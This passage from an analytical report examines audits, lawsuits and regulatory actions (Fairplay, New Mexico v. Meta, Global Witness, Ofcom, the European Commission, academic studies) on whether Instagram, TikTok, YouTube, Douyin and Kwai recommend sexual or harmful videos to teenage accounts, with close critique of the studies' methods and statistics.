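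Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, published in September 2025, tested 47 of the 53 safety tools for teenagers listed on Meta's website. Researchers at Cybersecurity for Democracy, which also published Edelson's experiment, worked with Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer who has testified to Congress about the company. For the tests, they posed as teenagers, parents and ill-intentioned adults. They rated a tool red if it no longer existed or if someone could get around it in less than three minutes, yellow if it worked with serious limitations, and green if it worked as described.

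Thirty features were rated red, nine yellow and eight green. All eight features related to sensitive content were rated red. The researchers' teenage accounts still received recommendations of graphic sexual descriptions and brief nudity, and pressing "not interested" made little difference to later recommendations.

The filter may still block some sexual videos even though all eight features failed, because a filter that blocks most but not all of them could get a red rating. The eight also include search restrictions and ways to give the recommender feedback, as well as the content control. Fairplay says it did not measure how often teenagers see harmful videos. Meta told The Independent that teenagers in the new accounts "saw less sensitive content" and had less unwanted contact, which could be true despite the red ratings. Only figures from before and after the launch could test that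 claim, and Fairplay complains that Meta does not publish them.

In June 2026, the Cybersafety Research Center, run jointly by New York University and Northeastern, conducted a broader test of 86 child safety features on four platforms. The researchers, led by Edelson, checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically find and use it, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. Only 35 met both criteria. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives the number tested on each platform, and Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* gives the failure rates.

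| Platform | Features tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 50% |

Of the 51 features that failed, 34 were broken, including 12 that were also hard to find. Another eight worked but were hard to find in the settings, and the researchers could not trigger the remaining nine. TikTok's failures included search suggestions that steered a minor's account towards harmful topics.

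A Meta spokesperson told Duffy that the report was "fundamentally flawed" and in most cases misrepresented the features or gave no evidence that they were broken. The company also argued that some features looked missing only because nothing had triggered them. For example, the researchers saw no warning screens on sensitive posts, perhaps because no sensitive posts had appeared. That is a fair objection to counting the warning screens as a failure, but it doesn't apply to features that the researchers saw fail.

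The table is a poor guide to what each platform recommends. Many of the features concern messages, bullying or time limits, and every feature counts equally. Half of TikTok's features failed in 2026, yet in 2024 its feed for a 13-year-old contained almost nothing suggestive. One effective filter on recommendations can reduce exposure to sexual videos more than a dozen tools that teenagers must find and switch on. Edelson drew a similar lesson from the features that passed, telling Northeastern that "making safety the default" works very well.

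None of the three tests repeated her 2024 comparison of a teenager's Reels with an adult's. Repeating it with Teen Accounts would be the most direct way to find out whether the age filter has improved.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, before Edelson ran her experiment, over what investigators had found using their own test accounts. Fox Business' *Facebook and Instagram accused of allowing predators to share tips* quotes the state's allegation that Facebook and Instagram directed children to sexually explicit images "even when the child has expressed no interest in this content". If so, the investigators' accounts needed to give even less of a signal than Edelson's to be shown sexual content.

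The state's accounts instead tested whether Meta would recognise children who had lied about their age. The invented children were 14 or younger, but the investigators registered all four with adult birth dates, as many real children do, and used computer-generated photographs of minors. A filter that relied on the registered age would not have applied to these accounts. PhoneArena's *New Mexico lawsuit claims Meta is enabling child exploitation on its platforms* adds that, two days after the investigators created a 13-year-old girl's account, Meta suggested that she follow someone who posted adult content on Facebook.

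These accounts were also less passive than Edelson's. At least one joined a Facebook group, and the suit alleges that the platforms enabled dozens of adults to contact children and press them for sexual images. Such activity could have influenced the recommendations, which makes it harder to tell what the recommender would have shown a child who did nothing.

The case also drew on internal documents. Fortune (2024) reported on passages that became public in January 2024, which the state presents in its complaint as evidence of Meta's "historical reluctance" to keep children safe. At the trial in early 2026, the state's lawyers argued that Instagram's recommendation algorithm and its pursuit of engagement had exposed young users to harm. According to MLex, they also contrasted the company's public assurances about teenagers' safety with research it had kept secret. Meta answered that it worked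 hard to protect users and had been open about the difficulty of finding and removing harmful content.

The jury sided with the state on March 24, 2026, after nearly seven weeks. PBS News' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026) reports that the jurors found Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, in part by hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation. They awarded the maximum of $5,000 per violation. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that they applied this amount to 37,500 users on each of two counts, "unconscionable practices" and misrepresenting the platforms' safety. The total was $375 million for 75,000 violations.

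The jury ruled on what Meta told the public and how it treated its users. It did not have to decide how often Instagram recommends sexual videos to minors, so the verdict adds little to Edelson's and the Journal's measurements.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase of the trial without a jury. When the state asked for court-ordered changes to the platforms, Meta threatened to withdraw Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from New Mexico, according to Gioino (2026). On August 6, Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that he found the company had intentionally used content recommendations, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications to keep people, especially teenagers, on its platforms longer. He also found that the platforms had contributed to child sexual exploitation.

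Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treating young people, which brought the total to $942 million. That total is about six days of the company's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion. The changes he ordered may matter more. Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) lists a cap on the hours that people under 17 can spend on the platforms, better handling of reports of child sexual abuse, and improved age checks in New Mexico. The checks include using AI to estimate a person's age from their friends and what they post and watch.

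Better age estimates would help children whose accounts Meta treats as adults', as it did those of the children the state's investigators invented. Better estimates alone would not protect a 13-year-old who gives her real age, as Edelson's did, because the recommendations also have to change. Newsday's list does not include the separate recommender for teenagers suggested in Meta's own 2022 analysis.

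Meta said in August that it would appeal, and it can ask not to pay until a higher court has heard the case. New Mexico won a much larger penalty in October 2026 over a different complaint, that Meta had deceived users about privacy on Facebook, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).

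## TikTok search suggestions that led child accounts to pornography

In Edelson's 2024 test, TikTok showed a 13-year-old's account almost nothing suggestive in its main feed. A year later, researchers at the campaign group Global Witness reached pornography on TikTok by opening the search bar on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and tapping phrases that the app suggested.

### Seven accounts on clean phones

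Global Witness, which usually investigates how large technology companies affect democracy, human rights and the climate debate, came across the suggestions in April 2025 while working on something else. Its researchers told TikTok, which said it had taken immediate action. When they checked again with four new accounts in late July and early August, TikTok was still suggesting sexual searches, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*.

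The full report, published on October 3, 2025, covers seven British accounts, so three must date from the earlier tests. According to Nicolaci da Costa in *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*, the researchers gave each account an age of 13, the youngest TikTok accepts, and ran it on a phone they had reset to factory settings, so there was no search history. They also turned on Restricted Mode, which TikTok says limits "sexually suggestive content", among other things.

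TikTok showed three of the accounts sexualised search suggestions the first time the researchers opened the search bar. All seven accounts reached pornography within a few taps, and one needed only two, according to WJBC. The results ranged from suggestive clips to explicit films, which TikTok forbids for users of any age. Uploaders had hidden the explicit material inside innocent-looking content, and TikTok's moderation had missed it.

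An account reached pornography only if someone tapped one of the sexualised suggestions, and a 13-year-old looking for football clips might have ignored them all. But TikTok showed such suggestions to three accounts when someone merely opened the search bar, which nearly every user does eventually.

Seven accounts are too few to estimate how often this happens. If the accounts were independent, three in seven would be compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 82%. They may not have been independent, because new accounts with the same stated age and country could all get similar suggestions. But there is some evidence that the problem went beyond the test accounts. The researchers saw comments from other TikTok users, of unknown age, who were baffled by the sexualised searches the app was recommending to them.

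### The platform proposes the words

A typed search is good evidence of what a user wants, but with a search suggestion, the platform chooses the words and the user only has to tap them. TikTok displayed its suggestions under the heading "you may like", which would also suit a list of recommended videos. Global Witness's central complaint was that TikTok's search algorithms "actively push minors towards pornographic content", which goes beyond hosting pornography that minors could find.

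A search suggestion is therefore a recommendation with one extra step, because TikTok recommends a phrase and the child has to tap it to see the videos. That step gives the child a chance to stop, but it also makes a mistake more serious. A feed shows one unwanted video at a time, and the child can swipe to something else, while a tap on a sexual phrase brings up a whole page of results on the same subject. The entry rate depends on the suggestions, but the staying rate on the results page will be high almost by design, because a search engine is supposed to return videos that match the words.

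Tapping a suggested search can also skew later recommendations. A child might tap a phrase out of curiosity, or without understanding it. If TikTok records that tap as an ordinary search, the record won't show that TikTok suggested the phrase. YouTube's 2016 recommender used past searches in much the same way as past views, so a similar system would then recommend more videos on the subject. Global Witness's results don't show whether TikTok's feed does this.

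### Where the suggestions may come from

The best public clue to how TikTok chooses its suggestions is the label "Others have searched for", which, if accurate, means that other people's searches are one source. In late May 2026, the campaign group People vs Big Tech opened four new British accounts for 13-year-olds, again on factory-reset phones with Restricted Mode on. Its researchers searched for hashtags about weight loss, depression and self-harm. People vs Big Tech's *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children from suicide, self harm* (2026) reports that TikTok then showed one account a further suggestion, under that label, that encouraged self-harm.

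The rest is inferred from how recommenders usually work. A new account has no searches of its own, so the obvious substitute is whatever is popular among people who live in the same country or use the same language. If the system pools adults and children, phrases popular with adults will appear on children's accounts. TikTok could reduce this by counting only minors' searches, but some sexual phrases would remain, because some adults register as minors and some teenagers search for sexual material.

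The system can probably also link search phrases to videos through shared audiences. If many people who watch a certain dance clip then search for something sexual, the system can learn to suggest that search to others who watch the clip. It would have little basis for using such links on an account that has watched nothing, so popularity is the more likely explanation for the three accounts that received sexualised suggestions straight away.

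Suggesting a phrase may also make it more popular. Suppose 1,000 people a day type a sexual phrase, and TikTok then suggests it to 500,000 people, of whom 2% tap it. That adds 10,000 searches a day. If the system counts taps and typed searches alike, the phrase now looks eleven times as popular as it was, even though only 1,000 people typed it. Taps from shocked or puzzled users would count too. A platform can avoid this feedback loop by not counting taps on its own suggestions. There is no public evidence of whether TikTok does this.

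### A filtered feed beside an unfiltered search box

Edelson's finding of an almost clean feed is consistent with pornography appearing in the search results. The feed stayed almost clean even after testers had used a minor's account to search for adult performers, so its protection evidently did not depend on the user's searches. That is a strength in a feed filter, but it also means that the feed can stay clean while search results do not, and testers who only scroll the feed will not detect the problem.

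The most likely reason is that TikTok's main feed and its search draw on different sets of videos. TikTok keeps some permitted videos out of the main feed because they might shock people who had not asked for them. A platform has reason to show a wider range of videos to people who search, because they have asked for what they see, but this doesn't apply when the platform itself suggested the search.

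A feed filter can examine a video's pictures, sound and caption, but a search suggestion is only a few words long. A list of forbidden words won't catch a phrase that is new, misspelt or innocent in other contexts. Running the search and checking its results before suggesting a phrase would work better. Even this would fail if the platform had not recognised the explicit videos among the results, and Global Witness found such videos. Pornography reached the test accounts because TikTok left the videos online and suggested phrases that led to them.

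Search suggestions should be the easiest of these systems to make safe for children. A user may be annoyed when a platform mistakenly blocks a search they typed, but won't notice that a suggestion was withheld. TikTok could show 13-year-olds only suggestions that a person has approved, or none at all, and they could still type whatever they liked. TikTok would lose some of the extra viewing that suggestions produce.

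### TikTok's changes

TikTok told Nicolaci da Costa that it had immediately investigated the claims, removed content that broke its rules and launched improvements to its search suggestions. It did not describe the improvements. The company also cited its more than 50 safety features and settings for teenagers, and the roughly six million underage accounts it removes worldwide each month.

TikTok had also promised immediate action in April 2025, before the summer tests found the same problem. TikTok can quickly remove the phrases that a campaign group reports, but if suggestions come from what people search for, new phrases will replace them. The 2026 tests by People vs Big Tech suggest that TikTok still had trouble with suggestions on other subjects, but those accounts had first searched for worrying hashtags, which gave TikTok a signal that Global Witness's accounts had not. The two groups'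 tests are also less independent than they look, since Ava Lee, who presented the first for Global Witness, now runs People vs Big Tech. Neither the 2026 tests nor TikTok's statements establish whether a new teenage account still receives sexual suggestions.

TikTok also reports that it removes nine in ten violating videos before anyone views them, but it can only count the violating videos it finds. Suppose it finds 1,000, removes 900 of them unseen, and never detects another 500. It would report 90%, but the true share would be 60%. Explicit clips hidden inside innocent ones are especially likely to be missing from the count.

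### What British law requires

Since July 25, 2025, platforms that children are likely to use have had to protect them from harmful content under the UK's Online Safety Act. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the duties in section 12 of the act and sets them out in *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children from encountering harmful content* (2026). Platforms must use "proportionate systems and processes" designed to prevent children of any age from encountering the most serious category of legal but harmful material, which includes pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. For other harmful content, such as bullying, platforms must protect the age groups at risk.

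Platforms must also use highly effective age checks to keep the most serious category of content from children, unless their terms ban it for all users. TikTok bans pornography for all users, so it may be exempt from using these checks for pornography. It would still have to prevent children from encountering it.

The act covers what children encounter on a service, so the duty should apply to search suggestions as much as to the main feed. The media lawyer Mark Stephens, quoted in Global Witness's report, called the findings "a clear breach" of the act. He may be right, but no court or regulator has ruled on it. Only the tests after July 25 can be evidence of a breach, because the duties did not apply before then. The law asks for proportionate systems, and a decent system can sometimes fail, but a failure that returns three months after a warning is harder to excuse.

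### Ofcom's case against TikTok

On March 12, 2026, Ofcom wrote to the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube with four demands, one of which was to stop pushing harmful content to children in their feeds. Ofcom was disappointed by the replies, which it described in *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026). TikTok and YouTube maintained that their feeds were already safe for children and promised no significant changes.

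Ofcom had survey evidence to the contrary. In late 2025, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing or hearing harmful content in the previous four weeks, about the same as before the duties took effect. When asked about one such occasion, 35% said they had been scrolling through a feed, the most common answer. Children named TikTok more often than any other service. But the survey is weak evidence about pornography because bullying and hateful content were the most common kinds. It also relied on what children remembered.

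Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube legally binding requests for information about how their recommenders work. It is also considering newer powers to commission expert reports or watch the systems operate in real time. It has some reason not to rely on written answers alone, because an earlier Ofcom case, which TikTok settled in May 2024, concerned the company's duty to supply information.

On July 16, 2026, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether TikTok is breaking section 12. One of its main concerns was that TikTok infers users' ages from signals such as their behaviour, which may fail to identify a significant proportion of children. Ofcom told platforms that use such methods to switch to stronger ones or prove theirs work. TikTok said it met the UK's rules, according to The Express Tribune's *UK opens probe into TikTok's child safety measures* (2026). If Ofcom finds a breach,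 it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block the service. Ofcom expected to spend at least three months gathering evidence and promised an update in October. It does not appear to have announced a finding since.

Global Witness's accounts all gave an age of 13, so better age checks would not have changed anything for them. The case applies to them through the wider duty to keep pornography from children whose age the platform already knows.

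In June 2026, the British government announced restrictions on social media for under-16s, which would affect users of the age that Global Witness tested. Ofcom (2026) wrote to remind platforms in August that the plans do not change their existing duties.

### The European Commission's findings

The European Union's Digital Services Act relies on risk assessments. Article 35 requires the largest platforms to take effective measures against "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors. *Historia de un fracaso sistémico* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, notes that the article lists 11 kinds of measure a platform can use. The act gives platforms more choice than the British duties do, but the European Commission can object if a platform has overlooked a risk or responded too weakly.

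The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on February 19, 2024. The proceedings cover, among other matters, the recommender's "rabbit hole effect" and the risk that minors who misstate their age will have an age-inappropriate experience, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches…*. In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings.

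| Date | Subject | Changes the Commission wants or has suggested |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and the personalised recommender | Limit or disable such features, enforce screen breaks, adapt the recommender |
| July 24 | Settings on minors' accounts | Show minors' videos by default only to people they have accepted, and stop recommending them in the main feed |
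| November 6 | Repeated recommendation of similar videos | Rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch |

The November findings deal most directly with engagement-driven recommendation. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that TikTok's ways of diversifying a feed do not work, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Officials said the findings were EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

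The case does not cover pornography. The investigators chose videos that were legal and broke none of TikTok's rules, such as videos about sadness or body image, to study the effect of repetition. None of the three sets of findings is mainly about search suggestions either.

All three are provisional, and TikTok can contest them before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). It had been more conciliatory in July, when it promised to "continue to engage constructively with the Commission" (McNeil, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book…*, 2026).

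The change that the Commission requested in November would help a teenager who stares at a video out of shock, because watching would no longer count as a request for more. It might not help a teenager who taps a suggested search. A recommender that gives more weight to explicit statements of what users want could treat that tap as one, so TikTok would have to distinguish the searches users type from the ones it suggests. The same problem will arise under the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The act would prohibit platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

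### Maldita.es and recommendations of abuse videos

Five days after the Commission published its November findings, Maldita.es compared TikTok's features with the requirements of Article 35. Its investigation had found more than 1,000 videos of child sexual abuse on the platform, aided by TikTok's own recommendations. Maldita.es argues that the platform's main features, which TikTok is legally expected to adapt to protect minors, were instead helping abusers.

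The researchers were following such material, so their accounts did not resemble an ordinary new user's. The investigation shows that TikTok's recommender could lead someone who had already found some of these videos to others, which is evidence about the staying rate. It does not show how likely a first-time teenage user is to be led to them. Global Witness's tests come closer to measuring that kind of likelihood, but for pornography.

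YouTube's recommender had similarly linked home videos of children to sexual videos in Brazil. Shared audiences could explain both cases, but neither Maldita.es nor Kaiser and his colleagues could examine the inner workings of the recommender they studied. Platforms have to remove abuse material, unlike innocent home videos, and a recommender that groups abuse videos together could help moderators who have identified a few find the rest.

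The European Commission's July findings concern TikTok settings that let the main feed recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. Ordinary videos like these could become part of such a group. The Commission wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos in the main feed. YouTube refused to make much the same change in 2019.

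## What new accounts are shown when they only scroll

Global Witness's accounts reached pornography because someone tapped a suggested search, and Edelson's Reels feeds filled with suggestive videos after she watched such videos to the end. Three other audits measured what accounts are shown when they give little or no sign of interest, mostly by scrolling passively without searching, liking, following or commenting. The share of videos they found harmful ranges from under 3% to almost half, and much of that difference probably comes from how the researchers measured harm.

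### Twenty seconds on every video

For *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues had people label 3,000 videos that YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok showed to new accounts with a stated age of 13 or 18. Each passive account scrolled through 300 videos and spent about 20 seconds on each, so its watch time didn't indicate a preference for any subject. However, the accounts immediately skipped videos that weren't in English, which may have led the recommender to favour English ones.

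On YouTube, the labellers judged 15% of the younger account's videos harmful, compared with 8.17% of the older account's. The gap on TikTok was smaller, 7.83% against 5.67%.

Those percentages include a lot of mild material. The researchers merged the three platforms' rules into one list, which covers spam and misinformation as well as violence and sex, and graded each harmful video as low, medium or high severity. One low-severity example was a stand-up routine with jokes about political revolutions. On YouTube, videos of medium or high severity made up about 0.5% of both the 13-year-old's and the 18-year-old's feeds. The difference between the two accounts therefore comes entirely from low-severity videos, which are the hardest to distinguish from harmless ones.

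The paper gives no separate figure for sexual videos. Most of them would fall under "Sensitive & Mature Themes", which made up 5% of the videos shown to the 13-year-old's YouTube account and 2.33% of those shown to the 18-year-old's. But the researchers describe this category as violence, car crashes and other accidents, along with some suggestive videos. Two other categories could include sexual material, one for abuse and one for content that sexualises or endangers minors. Across all three categories, sexual videos made up at most about 7% of what the 13-year-old's account was shown and 2.7% of what the 18-year-old's was shown, and probably much less.

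Eltaher and colleagues conclude that 13-year-olds meet more harmful videos than 18-year-olds. Their design gives weak support for this, because they describe only one passive account for each age on each platform. A chance difference between two feeds would look exactly like an effect of age. (Some figures may combine two runs, since 8.17% of 300 videos would be 24.5.)

Another pair of accounts in the same study suggests how large such chance differences can be. A second YouTube account for a 13-year-old also watched 300 videos for 20 seconds each, but stopped twice to search, first for ordinary terms such as "football" and then for riskier ones. The riskier search should, if anything, have raised the rate of harmful videos, but the rate was only 8%, and 8.33% for the matching 18-year-old's account. The two accounts for 13-year-olds were treated almost identically but differed by seven points,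 as much as the passive accounts of different ages did.

The labelling could also have contributed. Each researcher managed a different set of accounts, so if the same researcher was also the first to label those accounts' videos, a strict labeller could have raised one account's rate. A second person checked the flagged videos, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch harmful videos that the first person missed.

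YouTube's parental settings also limit the comparison. When the researchers registered a 13-year-old, YouTube required a parent to choose the level of restriction. They chose the loosest, which comes close to adult access, to simulate a child whose parents are barely involved. The results therefore don't show what YouTube recommends under stricter settings. The loose settings also don't explain why the child's feed had nearly twice the adult rate, because they could at most make it resemble an adult's.

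If the gap is real, YouTube may have been recommending what other 13-year-olds watch. The largest category on the younger account, at 5.5%, was mental and behavioural health, which includes dangerous challenges.

The study also reports that the first harmful video on YouTube reached the 13-year-old after an average of 3 minutes and 6 seconds. This adds little to the 15% figure, because at that rate the first harmful video should be about the seventh, which would come a little over two minutes in at 20 seconds per video.

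### One video in four on TikTok

Saffari and Pierri used three accounts for each combination of age and country, so that one unusual feed would affect the results less. They collected 36,971 videos in two periods. From late December 2025 to mid-January 2026, the accounts in France, Italy and Sweden only scrolled. In April 2026, they scrolled, searched for words related to seven kinds of harm, and scrolled again. An AI model labelled about a tenth of the videos, plus some extra videos from the scrolling before and after the searches.

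The model flagged these percentages of the videos shown to 13-year-olds:

| | France | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, scrolling only | 24.5 | 27.9 | 23.7 |
| In categories restricted to adults | 12.2 | 17.2 | 8.6 |
| In categories forbidden to everyone | 12.2 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| April, scrolling before a search | 9.5 | 44.2 | 12.5 |
| April, search results | 41.5 | 43.1 | 36.7 |

In winter, about one in four videos shown to accounts aged 13 was harmful in each of the three countries. Each rate comes from roughly 150 labelled videos and has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the differences between countries at that age are too small to distinguish from chance. At 19, the rates did differ: 22.5% in France, 38.4% in Sweden and 48.6% in Italy.

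Sexually suggestive videos were the largest harm category at every age in every country. Their share of the harmful videos ranged from 21.7% for 13-year-olds in Sweden to 50% for 16-year-olds in Italy. The April searches included sexual words, which would have raised those shares, but suggestive videos were also common without any search. Across all ages, they made up 12.2% of the winter feed in France, 15.8% in Sweden and 23.8% in Italy. TikTok allows such videos for adults and restricts them for minors, so most of them are inappropriate for a 13-year-old but do not violate TikTok's policy.

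TikTok's age filter seems to have kept some videos restricted to adults out of minors' feeds. In Sweden, such videos made up 8.6% of the 13-year-olds' winter feed and 24.5% of the 40-year-olds'. The difference was smaller in Italy, at 17.2% against 26.7%, and there was almost none in France. Videos in the forbidden categories were no rarer for minors, which makes sense if TikTok tries equally hard to remove them for everyone.

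For most combinations of age and country, the videos in the accounts' winter feeds averaged between four and seven million plays, as one would expect if TikTok shows new users what is already popular. Popularity may also explain part of Italy's higher rate. In the Italian feeds, the model flagged 19.2% of videos that also appeared in another country's feeds and 41.7% of those that appeared only in Italy, so something about the videos that circulate in Italy raised the rate. A shortage of moderators does not fully explain the difference, because TikTok had about four times as many moderators for Italian as for Swedish.

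Between 35% and 56% of search results were harmful, which was 1.5 to 7.5 times the rate just before the search in ten of the twelve combinations of age and country. The exceptions were the 13- and 16-year-olds in Italy, whose feeds already had so many harmful videos that searching made no clear difference. Saffari and Pierri point out that a search for harmful words should be expected to return harmful videos, so it is more informative that 13-year-olds got nearly as many as adults. Between 24% and 35% of the 13-year-olds' search results belonged to categories that TikTok restricts to adults, another sign that its search protects minors less well than its main feed.

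When the accounts went back to scrolling, the rates returned to within a few points of their starting levels. This slightly eases the worry that one search could distort a child's feed for days, but with about 100 videos labelled before and 100 after, the test could easily miss a rise of less than ten points. The accounts also moved on from each video in the feed within about a second. A curious child who searched would probably watch some of the results, which could affect the feed more than the search itself.

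Some scrolling rates in the table changed sharply between winter and April, even though the stated ages, countries, scrolling script and AI labeller were the same. The rate for 13-year-olds fell by more than half in France and rose by more than half in Italy, while the rate for Italian 19-year-olds fell from 48.6%, the highest in the study, to 6.9%. Some of this is sampling error, and the April accounts scrolled through far fewer videos before searching. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat the rate from any one fortnight as a lasting property of TikTok.

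### What the AI labeller does to the rates

Saffari and Pierri's labeller, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with native speakers on 75% of the 290 test videos it managed to label. Because most videos were harmless, it would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Its Cohen's kappa, which is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, was (0.752 − 0.575)/(1 − 0.575) = 0.42. Two native speakers judging the same video agreed 80% of the time before they settled their differences, for a kappa of 0.54.

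People judged 100 of the 290 videos harmful. The model flagged only 52 of those, plus 24 that people considered harmless. Because it flagged 76 videos in total rather than 100, the published rates are probably too low on average. The model undercounted most in France, where the totals suggest a correction factor of about 1.5, and least in Sweden, where the factor is about 1.2. Corrected this way, the winter rates at age 13 are about 37% in France and Italy and 29% in Sweden. The corrections are based on fewer than 100 videos per country, so they mainly show how easily the order of the countries could change.

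The labeller also wrongly flagged 24 of 190 harmless videos in the test, or almost 13%. At that rate, a feed with no harmful videos would appear to be about 13% harmful. Several of the April feeds had lower rates than this, so the false alarm rate must have varied between feeds, and the test doesn't show what it was in any particular feed.

The model was worse at identifying the type of harm. When it and the native speakers both judged a video harmful, they chose the same main category for only 29% of these videos. Most disagreements were between similar categories, such as nudity and suggestive content. The finding that some kind of sexual material was the most common harm is therefore more reliable than the exact share of suggestive videos. The division between restricted and forbidden categories is also less certain than it appears in the table.

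### Harmful videos of teenagers on Douyin and Kwai

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, studied a narrower class of video on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and Kuaishou, which they call Kwai. They counted only videos that feature or target teenagers and could foreseeably harm them. A suggestive video of an adult, like those that dominated the Instagram test feeds, would count only if it targeted teenagers.

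The researchers surveyed 683 pupils aged 12 to 17 about how they use short-video apps, then created accounts to match. Some were new accounts with no activity. Others first liked 10 to 20 ordinary videos and followed 30 to 50 ordinary creators, on topics such as campus life and study tips. After that, the researchers only collected what the apps recommended, pausing four to eight seconds between requests to imitate viewing. Users under 14 must verify their identity, so the youngest accounts had a stated age of 14.

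An AI model trained on 3,510 hand-labelled videos judged the recommendations. Of 168,165 videos collected in July, October and December 2025, it flagged 10,268, or 6.11%. A second model sorted the flagged videos by kind:

| Kind of harm | Share of flagged videos |
|---|---|
| Sexualised videos of minors | 53.2% |
| Life-threatening risks | 16.8% |
| Unhealthy habits, such as smoking and drinking | 10.4% |
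| Violence among young people | 7.8% |
| Self-injury and extreme body modification | 3.8% |
| Harmful influence on behaviour, such as dropping out of school | 2.7% |
| Recruitment of minors for fraud or illegal work | 2.8% |
| Bizarre but not dangerous challenges | 2.5% |

The first category, which the paper calls "Child Sexual Exploitation Imagery", made up about 3.3% of all recommended videos. Its definition is much wider than the illegal material its name suggests, and includes suggestive dancing and poses. When annotators suspected that a video was illegal, they stopped labelling it and reported it to the platform.

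This labeller did far better in tests than the one on TikTok, with an accuracy of 94%, but its false alarms matter more because harmful videos were rarer. In a test on 1,000 videos from live feeds, it wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. The published scores imply that about half of those 1,000 videos were harmful, so they were not a typical sample of a feed. If the labeller had made errors at the same rate in the main collection, false alarms would account for about 4.2 of the 6.11 percentage points. Its error rate must have been lower in at least one set of Douyin feeds, where it flagged only 2.65% of all videos, harmful and harmless together. If it wrongly flagged at most 2.65% of videos overall, the true rate of harmful videos would be between about 3.5% and 6%.

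Stated age, sex and location made little difference to what the accounts received. Youth Mode, an optional setting that restricts the choice of videos, had a much larger effect. The labeller flagged none of the 8,551 videos the researchers collected with it on. Only 42% of the 12- and 13-year-olds in the survey and 31% of those aged 16 and 17 used it. Those who didn't mostly said they saw no need for it or found it dull.

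In the survey, 19% of the youngest group and about 31% of the two older groups recalled seeing sexual material. The paper reports these answers under its category for sexualised minors, but the questionnaire asked about "soft pornography" and did not mention the age of the people shown. The answers are therefore better evidence that teenagers come across suggestive videos in general than that they see sexualised minors.

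### A day of reading comments and a government campaign

In October, 4% of the videos shown to one of the accounts, which had a stated age of 17, were harmful. On December 6, the account opened the comment sections of more than 50 harmful videos without liking, sharing or writing anything. That day, 32.16% of its recommendations were harmful, and the next day 50.68% were. The rate stayed above 41% until December 10, then fell to 12% or 13% over the following two days.

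The "50% spike" described in the paper is the level the rate reached, not the size of the increase. The rate rose by 18.5 points from one day to the next, and more than twelvefold compared with October. Zhou and colleagues also call the behaviour passive browsing, which is true in that the account pressed no buttons to express approval. But opening the comments on 50 harmful videos is a strong and unusual signal, and few users would do it by accident. The test doesn't show whether opening the videos alone would have had the same effect. It also used only one account, so it can't show how typical the response was.

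On TikTok, a search had no detectable effect once the accounts went back to scrolling. On the Chinese app, one day's activity kept the rate above 40% for several days, and after six days it was still about three times the October level. The two tests differ in too many ways to establish why, but the account on the Chinese app had opened specific harmful videos, which may be a stronger signal to a recommender than a search term.

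The September 2025 campaign by the Chinese authorities against harmful videos involving minors had a larger effect than anything the accounts did to protect themselves could have had, short of switching on Youth Mode. The researchers followed two accounts with a stated age of 15:

| | July | October | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account with no activity | 14.64% | 2.90% | 3.13% |
| Account with ordinary likes and follows | 12.92% | 3.14% | 3.90% |

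Between July and October, the rate fell by 80% on the first account and 76% on the second. By December, the second account's rate had risen slightly, to 70% below its July level. The 6.11% rate for the whole collection therefore averages two very different periods, and a teenager who opened an account in July would probably have seen a much higher rate.

Data from two accounts isn't enough to prove that the campaign caused the fall. Schools are also on holiday in July, so pupils watch and upload at different times, and the platforms may have changed their recommenders for other reasons. But the drop was large and similar on both accounts. Steady false alarms would have added the same amount before and after, making the proportional drop look smaller than it was.

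When the researchers checked in January 2026, only 38% of the harmful videos they had found on Kwai in June were still online, compared with 96% of those they had found in October. The June videos had three more months to disappear, but most would still have been online if they had disappeared at the same rate as the October videos. The campaign seems to have removed many existing videos without creating a system that quickly removes new ones.

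### TikTok accounts that did show an interest

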